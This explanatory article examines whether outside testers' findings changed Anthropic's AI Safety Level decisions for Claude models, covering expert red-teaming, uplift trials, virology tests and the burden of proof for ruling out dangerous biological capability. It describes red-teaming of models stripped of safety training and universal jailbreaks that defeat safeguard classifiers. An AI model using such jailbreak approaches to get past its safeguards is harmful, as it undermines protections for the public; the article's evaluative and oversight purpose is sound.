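# Whether outside testers' findings changed Anthropic's AI Safety Level determinations

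## How is a Claude model's safety level decided, and what would count as outsiders changing it?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Since September 2023 it has followed a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties a model's dangerous abilities to required protections. The protections come in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic tests a new model when it is markedly more capable than its predecessors. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, then decide which level the model needs.

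Outsiders supply part of the evidence for a model's safety level. Staff of the consulting firm Deloitte have questioned Claude models about biological weapons, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has written tests for them, and government institutes in Britain and the United States have examined them before release. Anthropic weighs outside findings together with its own and publishes only some of either, so it is hard to tell whether any of this has changed a level. A tester's report can be part of the evidence for a decision without having affected it.

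According to Anthropic's policy page, version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* governed these decisions from 15 October 2024 to 24 February 2026. Anthropic then rewrote the policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated the page on 2 December 2026. Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say, and the ASLs remain as names for the protections around existing models.

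### The levels and the thresholds

An ASL is a set of protections, so "an ASL-3 model" means a model that Anthropic stores and releases under ASL-3 protections. Each level has two standards. The deployment standard covers misuse by people with access to the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy.

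ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-2 means training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing a usage policy, publishing a description of each significant new model and using automated systems to detect misuse. Anthropic also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across a class of harmful questions. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves.

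ASL-3 has stricter requirements for both deployment and security. Anthropic must show that its safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that the model's weights are well protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. The standard does not require protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main deployment measure is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of answers, initially only those about biological weapons. Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

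ASL-4 is hardly defined. Anthropic expected its security standard to protect against theft by states and promised details in a later version of the policy. Looking back on the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left the higher levels "largely undefined". Anthropic had no finished list of ASL-4 protections, so a decision that a model does not need ASL-4 rests on a judgement about the model's abilities.

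A model needs a higher safety level when it crosses a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability specified in advance. The threshold that matters most in Claude's history is CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the policy's appendix, Anthropic defines it as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (some training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. A model that crosses CBRN-3 needs both halves of ASL-3.

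This definition leaves much room for judgement. The same policy's summary table uses the phrase "create/obtain and deploy", which, read strictly, would not cover a model that helps someone obtain a weapon but not use it. Anthropic concedes in footnotes that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. It works from a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with bodies such as the government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides how to interpret it. So a specialist who reports that a model gives novices significant help is applying a standard whose exact threshold Anthropic sets.

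CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, is the threshold that leads to ASL-4 and concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's working definition is a model that lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Two further thresholds concern models that do AI research, and their numbers do not match the ASL numbers. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic has reached "AI R&D-4" but needs only the ASL-3 security standard, along with a written case that the risks from its pursuing misaligned goals are acceptable.

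### From test results to a determination

Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full. A model qualifies if its scores on automated tests in risky domains correspond to at least four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order a full assessment at their discretion. Any other model needs no further testing.

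A full assessment has four parts:

1. Anthropic maps the likeliest and most consequential ways in which people could misuse the model.
2. It runs tests that should give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
3. It demonstrates that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot draw sufficiently useful help out of the model. Testers work with versions that have no safety training, because Anthropic assumes that an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it.
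4. It makes an informal forecast of how scores will move before the next round of testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes how two teams of employees divide the work. The Frontier Red Team evaluates the model for dangerous capabilities and writes up its findings in a Capability Report. The Alignment Stress Testing team then reviews and criticises the report. Anthropic calls this review independent, and it is independent of the people who wrote the report, but not of the company.

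For these two models, the Frontier Red Team tested many snapshots from different points in training. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic took the cautious approach and included the scores of all of them in the report. Evidence came in throughout the work from automated tests, expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model at length, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Towards the end, Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results. The Frontier Red Team then issued the final Capability Report, the Alignment Stress Testing team commented on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the determination, the formal decision on which ASL each model needed.

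If they decide to release, version 2.2 requires them to first share the decision, the Capability Report and all feedback, including any from outside, with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic describes the Board and the Trust as overseeing the process, but under version 2.2 neither votes on the level.

Before Anthropic can release a model that it has determined needs ASL-3, the same two people must separately decide that the protections in place meet the required standard. They base this safeguards decision on a Safeguards Report, and they must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic must also check before release that the model does not need ASL-4. If the safeguards fall short, Anthropic must restrict the model or adopt interim measures that give the same assurance until the full ones are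 ready.

Outside evidence can affect one of these decisions without affecting the other. If a specialist gets a usable plan for producing a pathogen from a version of the model with no safety training, that is evidence about the model's ability and bears on the determination. A universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers would instead count against the safeguards. Anthropic ranks highly effective jailbreaks of this sort as the most concerning technique in its report on the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, but a hacker's discovery of one would not ordinarily raise the model's level, because Anthropic had already assumed jailbreaks when it measured what the model could do.

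### Duty, option and vote

Outside input is partly a duty under version 2.2 and partly an option. Roughly speaking, the duty weakens as the decision comes nearer.

| Stage | Anthropic's commitment in version 2.2 | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and running the assessment | "will solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" | Duty |
| Test results that outsiders already have | "should also be incorporated into the final assessment, when available" | Duty, where results exist |
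| Just before the decision | "may also solicit external expert input" | Option |
| Just before a high-stakes decision | "will likely solicit internal and external feedback" | Expectation |
| Finished report and conclusions | Will in general seek outside feedback, to refine later methods | Duty, aimed at the next round |
| Roughly once a year | Third-party review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" | Duty, but the level itself is off limits |

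Anthropic must therefore involve outsiders in testing and consider their results, but it can settle the level without asking any of them first. If a model needs more than ASL-2, Anthropic must notify the US government but does not need its consent. No outsider has a vote or a veto, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not require the company to publish or answer an outsider's dissent. Version 2.0 had the same steps for the capability decision and the same wording on feedback before and after it, so these also applied to the determinations of late 2024 and early 2025.

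An outsider without a vote can still tip the outcome, because of where Anthropic has placed the burden of proof.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic sorts its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a capability threshold if the model does badly enough. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but only if the model does dangerous things consistently and reliably. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants. Most of the tests in the 2025 system card are rule-out tests.

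On some tests, Anthropic has put figures on the gap between ruling a model out and ruling it in. In a set of long virology tasks, it treated a score below 50% as ruling the model out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as calling for more evaluation. In an uplift trial on planning a biological weapon, the average score of people who had the model was divided by the average score of people who did not. Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk, but it did not say what a ratio of 4 would mean.

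To keep a model at ASL-2 under the policy, Anthropic must make an affirmative case in the Capability Report that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. By 2026 this had happened in biology. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

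A rule-out therefore requires showing that the model cannot help with any important route to a weapon, and that the tests drew out its full ability. A single credible report that the model gives real help on one of those routes is enough to block the rule-out. A reassuring report supports only part of this case, and it may be reassuring only because the tester had too little time or asked the wrong questions.

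A test result can block a determination, but it doesn't have to. With many tests, some false alarms are inevitable. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm on a harmless model, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests of one model are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the people deciding need some freedom to discount a result. Anthropic has used that freedom. It set the threshold for SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test at the average score of human experts, 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored higher, and Anthropic released both under ASL-2. It regarded the test as saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to tell models apart.

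That reasoning is sound, but a saturated test also can't help rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic acknowledged this about a programming task on which the Claude 4 models exceeded the limit, calling it "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". The case for ruling out the capability then depends entirely on the remaining tests.

### How outsiders contribute

An outside tester, in the broad sense, is anyone not employed by Anthropic who tests a model, builds or grades a test, or judges the results. Some are specialists whom Anthropic pays under contract, and others are government institutes: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), since renamed CAISI. The 2025 system card has examples of nearly every kind of work they do.

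Many outsiders build tests. SecureBio wrote the virology test and another on whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Faculty.ai, a British AI company, helped Anthropic develop a set of computational biology tasks, and outside partners helped set their lower and upper thresholds. Helping to set a threshold gives outsiders some say in what a score will mean before a model is tested. Specialists can have influence even earlier, by advising on which dangers to test for. Anthropic credits conversations with people from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere for its view that the main danger comes from long, repeated assistance, and much less from single facts.

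Outsiders also grade test results. Deloitte graded the weapon plans from the uplift trial against a detailed rubric, so the ratio that Anthropic compared with 2.8 and 5 reflects Deloitte's view of what makes a plan good. Outside experts graded the models' answers to Deloitte's 33 questions, and Anthropic said that this human grading was unreliable.

Outsiders also take part as test subjects. For the uplift trial, Anthropic recruited participants through two companies, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan, some with Claude and some with only basic internet resources. The participants produced the data but were not asked to judge the model's risk, so counting them as independent assessors would overstate how much outsiders contributed to that judgement.

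Most people would expect an outside test to produce its own verdict. In the ASL-3 red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days probing each model. They then wrote a report, with no set pass mark, on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. That is close to the question the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to answer. For ASL-4, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity ran a similar test over two days. The two government institutes also ran their own assessments of Claude Opus 4 before its release.

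Finally, reviewers judge Anthropic's reasoning and may never use the model themselves. Their role was the least developed under version 2. Anthropic consulted experts on its results, and the institutes were to receive a minimally redacted copy of the Capability Report, but the system card contains no reviewer's opinion of the argument as a whole. Anthropic did not provide for public reviews of that kind until the 2026 rewrite.

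The same organisation can fill several of these roles. Deloitte wrote questions, marked the trial and gave a verdict in one round of testing. "Deloitte's findings" may therefore mean either a score that Anthropic interpreted or a conclusion that Deloitte reached, and only the conclusion is an outsider's opinion about risk.

### When a finding has changed a level

Four labels cover the cases. A finding is *decisive* if the level would have been different without it, *contributory* if Anthropic gave it as one of several reasons, and *confirmatory* if it arrived after Anthropic had decided. It is *untraceable* if nobody has published it. If more than one label fits, the strongest one the evidence supports should apply.

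Suppose Anthropic runs three tests on a new model and also hires a specialist, who reports after three days that the model would get a novice past a step where such projects usually fail. In the first case, the model stayed below the rule-out line on all three tests, and the draft Capability Report recommends ASL-2. Then the specialist's report arrives, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot explain it away, so they release the model under ASL-3. The report was decisive, because without it they would have released the model under ASL-2. In the second case, the model had already scored far above the line on two of the three tests, and the draft recommended ASL-3. The same specialist's report would not change the level.

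| Anthropic's own tests | Specialist's report | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Reassuring | ASL-2 |
| Reassuring | Alarming | ASL-3 |
| Alarming | Reassuring | ASL-3 |
| Alarming | Alarming | ASL-3 |

The specialist's report can change the level only if Anthropic's own tests are reassuring, no matter how alarming or how good the report is. If those tests have already failed to clear the model, the report is redundant. It then counts as contributory if the record shows that Anthropic listed it among its reasons, and as confirmatory if the decision came first.

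A redundant finding may still have made the people deciding more confident, or quicker to decide. In the bottom row of the table, Anthropic's own tests are not decisive either, since the specialist's alarm would have been enough without them. Counterfactual tests of causation always have this problem when two causes occur together and either would have been enough alone.

Calling a finding "decisive" also requires evidence that companies seldom publish. One would need to know when Anthropic received the finding, when it made the decision (rather than when it announced it), and what level the rest of the evidence would have supported. Unless Anthropic has said that a report changed its decision, readers can only infer the last of these. Anthropic can also raise a level without any finding. When it released Claude Opus 4, it explained that its policy allows it to apply a higher standard than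 it is sure a model needs. It can therefore set the level before the testers have reported.

Inside and outside work can also be hard to separate. If SecureBio wrote one of Anthropic's own tests in the example and Deloitte graded it, outsiders contributed to the result that made the specialist's report redundant. Asking whether the level would have been different without that report can therefore give a different answer from asking whether it would have been different without any outside work. The four labels apply to single findings. They also apply to safeguards decisions, but these need a separate tally from level decisions, because a tester who forces Anthropic to repair a classifier has changed the protections without changing the level.

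A single reassuring finding cannot establish a rule-out, but Anthropic may have no substitute for it. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, which has assessed Claude models under a formal partnership since February 2024 and shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic. Without that work, a rule-out that covers nuclear weapons would be incomplete, so the agency's results could well be decisive in keeping a model at a lower level. Anthropic does not publish those results, and they cannot be traced in the public record.

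## Did contracted specialists' findings matter while every Claude model stayed at ASL-2?

Anthropic released every Claude model before May 2025 under ASL-2, so no outside finding had raised a model's level by then. Specialists' findings could still have mattered by giving Anthropic the reassurance it needed to keep a model at ASL-2. Anthropic published too little about the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to show whether they did. It published much more about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and relied heavily on one contractor, Deloitte, to justify keeping that model at ASL-2.

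### The Claude 3 and 3.5 models

Anthropic has published little about its early work with outside biologists. It worked with experts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on a test project on biological risks. In its post about the project, available as a copy on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic called the details of the findings "highly sensitive" and shared only general lessons.

For the Claude 3 models of March 2024, Anthropic set two early-warning thresholds in biology. One was a gain of more than 25% in accuracy when non-experts answered weapons-related questions with the model instead of with Google alone. The other was a 25% increase over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets. Crossing a threshold would not have raised the level by itself, but would have led Anthropic to consult experts and read the transcripts closely. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the largest model,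 Claude 3 Opus, crossed neither threshold, and "our expert consultants agreed". The card does not name these consultants or describe what they examined. Because Opus had already stayed below both thresholds in Anthropic's own tests, the consultants' agreement was at most a contributing factor in the determination.

Security experts had a more formal role. A model would reach the ASL-3 threshold for hacking only if it succeeded at least 20% of the time in two of six classes of difficult task and expert security researchers saw a professional's intuition in its transcripts. Opus scored 30% on one task. Anthropic's advisers read the transcripts and were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that the attacker had already reached the last, difficult step. On the published scores, the model would have stayed below the threshold whatever the advisers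 thought, because one task covers only one of the two classes required. Anthropic does not specify whether the advisers were outsiders or employees.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was not enough of an advance to require a full assessment, so Anthropic's testing was voluntary. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* says that METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI models work on their own, did "an initial exploration" of the model's ability to do so. When Anthropic upgraded the model that October, METR independently assessed it, and testers questioned it by hand about weapons. The British and American government institutes also tested the upgraded version. Anthropic's documents on the two releases report no results from METR and do not link its work to the model's safety level.

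The June addendum does describe a role for outside experts in the decision itself. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had exceeded preset limits, Anthropic planned to convene a council of the Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leaders and outside specialists to decide whether the model needed more testing or stronger protections. The model stayed below the limits, so no council was needed. The plan brought in outsiders only after the company's own tests showed that the model had exceeded a limit, so it gave them no chance to catch a danger those tests had missed.

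### The outside evidence on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the assessment of this model as the company's most rigorous to date. It lists six kinds of biology test, and outsiders were involved in all of them.

| Test | What outsiders did | Line set by Anthropic | Result |
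|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte questioned the model and reported on the risk | None | Critical errors; ASL-3 not warranted |
| Uplift trials | Deloitte graded the plans; Sepal AI supplied some participants | A ratio of 2.8 or less is acceptable | About 2.1 |
| Long virology tasks | SecureBio and Deloitte helped build them | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 69.7% |
| Virology multiple choice | SecureBio wrote the questions; Deloitte helped collect expert scores | Expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
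| Weapons knowledge | Outside experts graded the answers | At least expert level on 27 of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, on laboratory skills | FutureHouse wrote the questions | Human level on all four parts | Too easy to rule anything out |

Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days, using both the ordinary version and one without safety training. They found that it sometimes gave more accurate and relevant information than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It still made critical errors that would have prevented success in the real world. Anthropic concluded from the red-teaming that the model did not have capabilities warranting ASL-3 protections. That wording is Anthropic's, and the card does not quote Deloitte's report.

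According to the system card, some experts thought the model failed at too many critical points to carry out an attack from start to finish, while others pointed to notable improvements in its knowledge of parts of the process. Anthropic's launch-day post, *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), called the feedback "mixed" but attributed both observations to the same experts. The observations are compatible, since a model can know more and still fail. Anthropic does not report that any expert recommended ASL-3.

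In the uplift trials, each participant had 12 hours over two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants recruited through Sepal AI scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it. Anthropic re-scored this result when it tested the next generation of models. To reach the bound of 2.8, the assisted groups would have had to average 67% and 76%.

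Anthropic's second measure for these trials was less reassuring. Before the trials, it had registered an average of 80% among assisted participants as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and it took scores below 50% to mean that several key steps were wrong. The averages of 50% and 57% fell between the two thresholds. Anthropic associated a ratio of 5 with significant additional risk, but no group could have scored high enough to reach it, because five times 24% is 120%.

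The figures are also noisy. Anthropic gives the Sepal averages as 24% ± 9% and 50% ± 21%, but doesn't explain what the margins measure or how many people took part. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, roughly the size of the groups in the later Claude 4 trial, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.4. The bound of 2.8 would then be slightly less than two standard errors above the result. That would be moderate evidence that the true ratio was acceptable, and the employees' nearly identical ratio strengthens it.

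The participants also did not all use the same model. The system card describes the trial model as having its safeguards removed. But Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which calls the experiments "small", says the Sepal participants used two preview versions and describes only one as trained to be less likely to refuse. If the other sometimes refused, the trial understated the help available to an attacker who had bypassed the safeguards. Some employees used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Anthropic did not repeat the trials on the finished model, but it checked that the model's automated scores were similar to those of an earlier snapshot.

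In areas other than biology, outside specialists mostly built tests. Anthropic developed hacking challenges with specialist partners and used programming and research tasks from METR. In one METR task, a model must remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, two short of Anthropic's 20% threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that this was close, but the model was further below the limit on a second check, solving 23% of a set of hard software problems against a limit of 50%.

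### What carried the rule-out

The long virology tasks consisted of 13 subtasks on acquiring a pathogen, covering the design of the work and the laboratory protocols. The model scored 69.7%, which was in the range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic accepted that this test alone could neither rule ASL-3 in nor rule it out, so it needed other evidence to rule ASL-3 out. LAB-Bench and SecureBio's multiple-choice questions couldn't provide it, because Anthropic no longer considered LAB-Bench a valid rule-out test and the model had beaten the human baseline on SecureBio's questions. The remaining evidence was the red-teaming, the uplift trials and the 33 knowledge questions, whose human grading was variable.

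Anthropic granted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice at key steps than its predecessors, made fewer mistakes at critical ones and could keep a long task going. But it considered the model's total help with a weapons project limited, because such a project can fail at a single step and no trial participant, including the employee who scored 91%, produced a convincing plan without critical failures. This argument works only if the remaining errors would stop an attacker. The evidence for that came largely from Deloitte, whose staff saw such errors in their conversations with the model and also graded the plans.

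Anthropic would probably still have chosen ASL-2 without the verdict from Deloitte's three-day red-teaming, because it also had a ratio below its bound and a set of plans that all contained critical failures. The verdict did contribute to the decision, since Anthropic cited the red-teaming among its reasons. An alarming verdict could have blocked the rule-out, because the virology score was already in the middle zone and Anthropic would have struggled to make the affirmative case that its policy required.

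Without Deloitte's grading, there would be no uplift ratio, and the only published biology test still supporting ASL-2 would be the 33 questions, which outside experts also graded. Anthropic could have hired someone else to grade the plans, but on the published evidence, the rule-out in biology needed outside expertise. The unpublished evidence may have been stronger. Anthropic also drew on its own earlier real-world experiments and on the government institutes' analysis, but the card doesn't give the results of either.

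Deloitte gave both the red-teaming verdict and the grades, so the two are not fully independent checks. If its staff were too strict about what counts as a critical error, and this halved every score, the ratio would still be 2.1, but the finding that every plan failed might not hold. The red-teaming verdict could be wrong for the same reason.

An attacker would also have to turn a written plan into a weapon. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought hands-on laboratory skill was an important barrier, but some thought the barrier might be overstated. If the minority is right, a good plan is more useful to an attacker than Anthropic assumed. Participants had 12 hours, whereas Anthropic's later policy assumes an attacker with up to a year, who could find and correct some of the errors. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it "an open question" how scores on such tests translate into real-world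 risk, and Anthropic expressed the same uncertainty about its uplift trials. These doubts make the margin below 2.8 look less secure, though they don't show that ASL-2 was wrong.

Anthropic's own staff took longer than usual over the decision because the first results showed "complex patterns". The Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team went through several extra rounds of report and critique, challenging each other's assumptions. Anthropic does not say what they disagreed about or whether Deloitte's findings prompted any of the rounds. It does say that it gathered evidence from outside red-teamers during the process and consulted outside experts on the final results. Deloitte's findings therefore seem to have arrived in time to influence the determination. Anthropic also sent its report to METR and the government institutes for feedback, but the card does not include any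 replies.

At least one outside reader of the system card accepted the ASL-2 determination but thought the margin was thin. The blog post *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* noted that the uplift was below Anthropic's threshold, "but not by all that much", and that the virology score was near the middle of the uncertain zone. Its author worried that participants had less supporting software than attackers would soon be able to use, but still judged that the model was clearly not dangerous yet.

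### Faster classifiers and a warning

The level stayed the same, but Anthropic announced that it was speeding up the development and deployment of targeted classifiers and monitoring systems to supplement its ASL-2 measures. It cited the model's improvement in every domain and trials that had shown some uplift on weapons-related tasks. Deloitte had graded those trials, so outside work contributed to the change. Anthropic had already published a paper on classifiers, so the outside work did not start that effort. Anthropic gives no dates for the original and revised schedules, so the time gained is unknown.

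In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its biology research, which included the trials and the expert red-teaming, was part of why it believed its models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold. It said this had prompted it to invest more in having the stricter protections ready in time.

Anthropic also warned in the system card that, based on its recent weapons-related testing, it saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". This is consistent with its conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, because Anthropic's policy asks for enough distance to last until the next assessment, and a model can have that much even if its successor does not. Luca Righetti, one of the commentators quoted in *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, pointed out that OpenAI had also warned that its next models might reach its thresholds for chemical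 and biological risk.

Anthropic did not say how much of the warning was based on Deloitte's work and how much on its own tests. Three months later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

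## What did outside testers find in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Outside specialists contributed to all of the biology tests, which were the same for both models. Deloitte's specialists reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, and that Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 also scored higher on most of the tests, but several of the scores are noisy or hard to interpret.

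Seven of the tests concerned the ASL-3 threshold. SecureBio built or helped build three of these, one with Deloitte and the scientific consultancy Signature Science.

| Test | Built by | Graded by | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Anthropic, with Deloitte's rubric | Deloitte | A ratio of 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Expert red-teaming | Deloitte | Deloitte | None | Substantially increased risk in some parts | Too little improvement to increase harm |
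| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Not stated | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology multiple choice | SecureBio | Fixed answers | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge | Deloitte | Outside experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA screening | SecureBio | Not stated | One workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
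| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Fixed answers | Human level on all four parts | Reached on three | Not reached |

Anthropic ran every test in the table except the red-teaming, and it decided what the scores meant. Outsiders gave their own opinion of the risk only in the red-teaming.

### The planning trial

The uplift trial came closest to the situation the CBRN-3 threshold describes. One small group planned a weapon with only the internet, and two others also had a Claude model. The models had no safeguards, could reason at length and could use a research tool, but nobody told the participants how to use the tools. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a related trial with three groups of eight novices with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience.

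The internet group scored an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports that the Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 groups scored 1.70 and 2.53 times as high as the internet group. These ratios differ slightly from those of the rounded averages (1.68 and 2.52), presumably because Anthropic divided before rounding.

The Opus 4 group's average was 7 points below the 70% (2.8 × 25%) needed to reach Anthropic's bound of 2.8, so Opus 4 passed under the rule as written. Anthropic nonetheless called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

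The small size of the groups supports that caution. Anthropic gives margins of 13 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If these are again standard deviations for groups of nine, the ratio for Opus 4 has a standard error of about 0.5, so the bound is only about half a standard error above the result. If one person's plan in an internet group of nine had scored 23 points lower, that group's average would have fallen to about 22.5%, and the ratio would have reached the bound (63/22.5 = 2.8).

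Sonnet 4 was much further from the bound, by more than two standard errors on the same assumptions. Anthropic had used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, so 42% may be too low. But the final version would have had to do better than Opus 4 to reach 2.8. Anthropic called these results initial and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change its determination. The 21-point gap between the two assisted groups is firmer evidence than either ratio because it does not depend on how well the internet group did. The early snapshot may have widened the gap, though.

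Results from small trials like this are generally fragile. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer's trial with two groups of ten. Eight people in one group and nine in the other scored zero, so the entire difference in averages came from three plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier uplift studies. It classes Anthropic's ratios as descriptive statistics, while listing an OpenAI trial with 100 participants that used formal significance tests. But few developers had even a small trial to report. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

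A larger outside study doesn't settle how much Opus 4 helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the study's 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks with language models as without. But they could use several companies' models, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the data collection.

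As in the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no group could have reached Anthropic's higher threshold, a ratio of 5, if the maximum score was 100%. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and noted that Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. Anthropic also expressed this threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg's best guess was that this means the gain divided by the assisted score. The two versions would then be identical, because (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, and Opus 4 would be at about 0.6. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) called the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. In practice, the trial could rule out ASL-3 or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model needed ASL-3.

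Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the plans of people with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer such failures than those of the internet group. An attacker with months to spare would therefore have fewer failures to find and fix.

The trial also tested only planning. In 2024 Anthropic had run a pilot in a real laboratory with eight people and basic protocols. It found no sign that Claude helped, but the participants without Claude also did surprisingly well. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude would help with harder laboratory work, and it gives some reason to doubt that a lack of practical skill would stop a novice.

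### How a new rubric changed an old result

In May 2025 Anthropic gave a ratio of 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, down from about 2.1 in February, based on an updated rubric from Deloitte. Anthropic did not publish the new averages or explain what Deloitte had changed.

Stricter marking that cut every score by the same proportion would not have produced this drop, so the new rubric must have lowered the scores of plans written with Claude relative to those written without it. If the internet group's average had stayed at 24%, for example, the Claude group's average would have had to fall from 50% to about 37%. The published figures fit two explanations. Deloitte may have stopped giving credit for details that Claude supplied but that mattered little to a plan's success, or it may have given more credit for easy steps that everyone got right.

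Opus 4's ratio is 65% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new figure of 1.53, and Sonnet 4's is 11% higher. Compared with the old figure of 2.1, Opus 4's ratio would be only about 20% higher, and Sonnet 4 would appear to help people less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. The 65% increase is the better estimate for Opus 4 because it compares scores from the same rubric.

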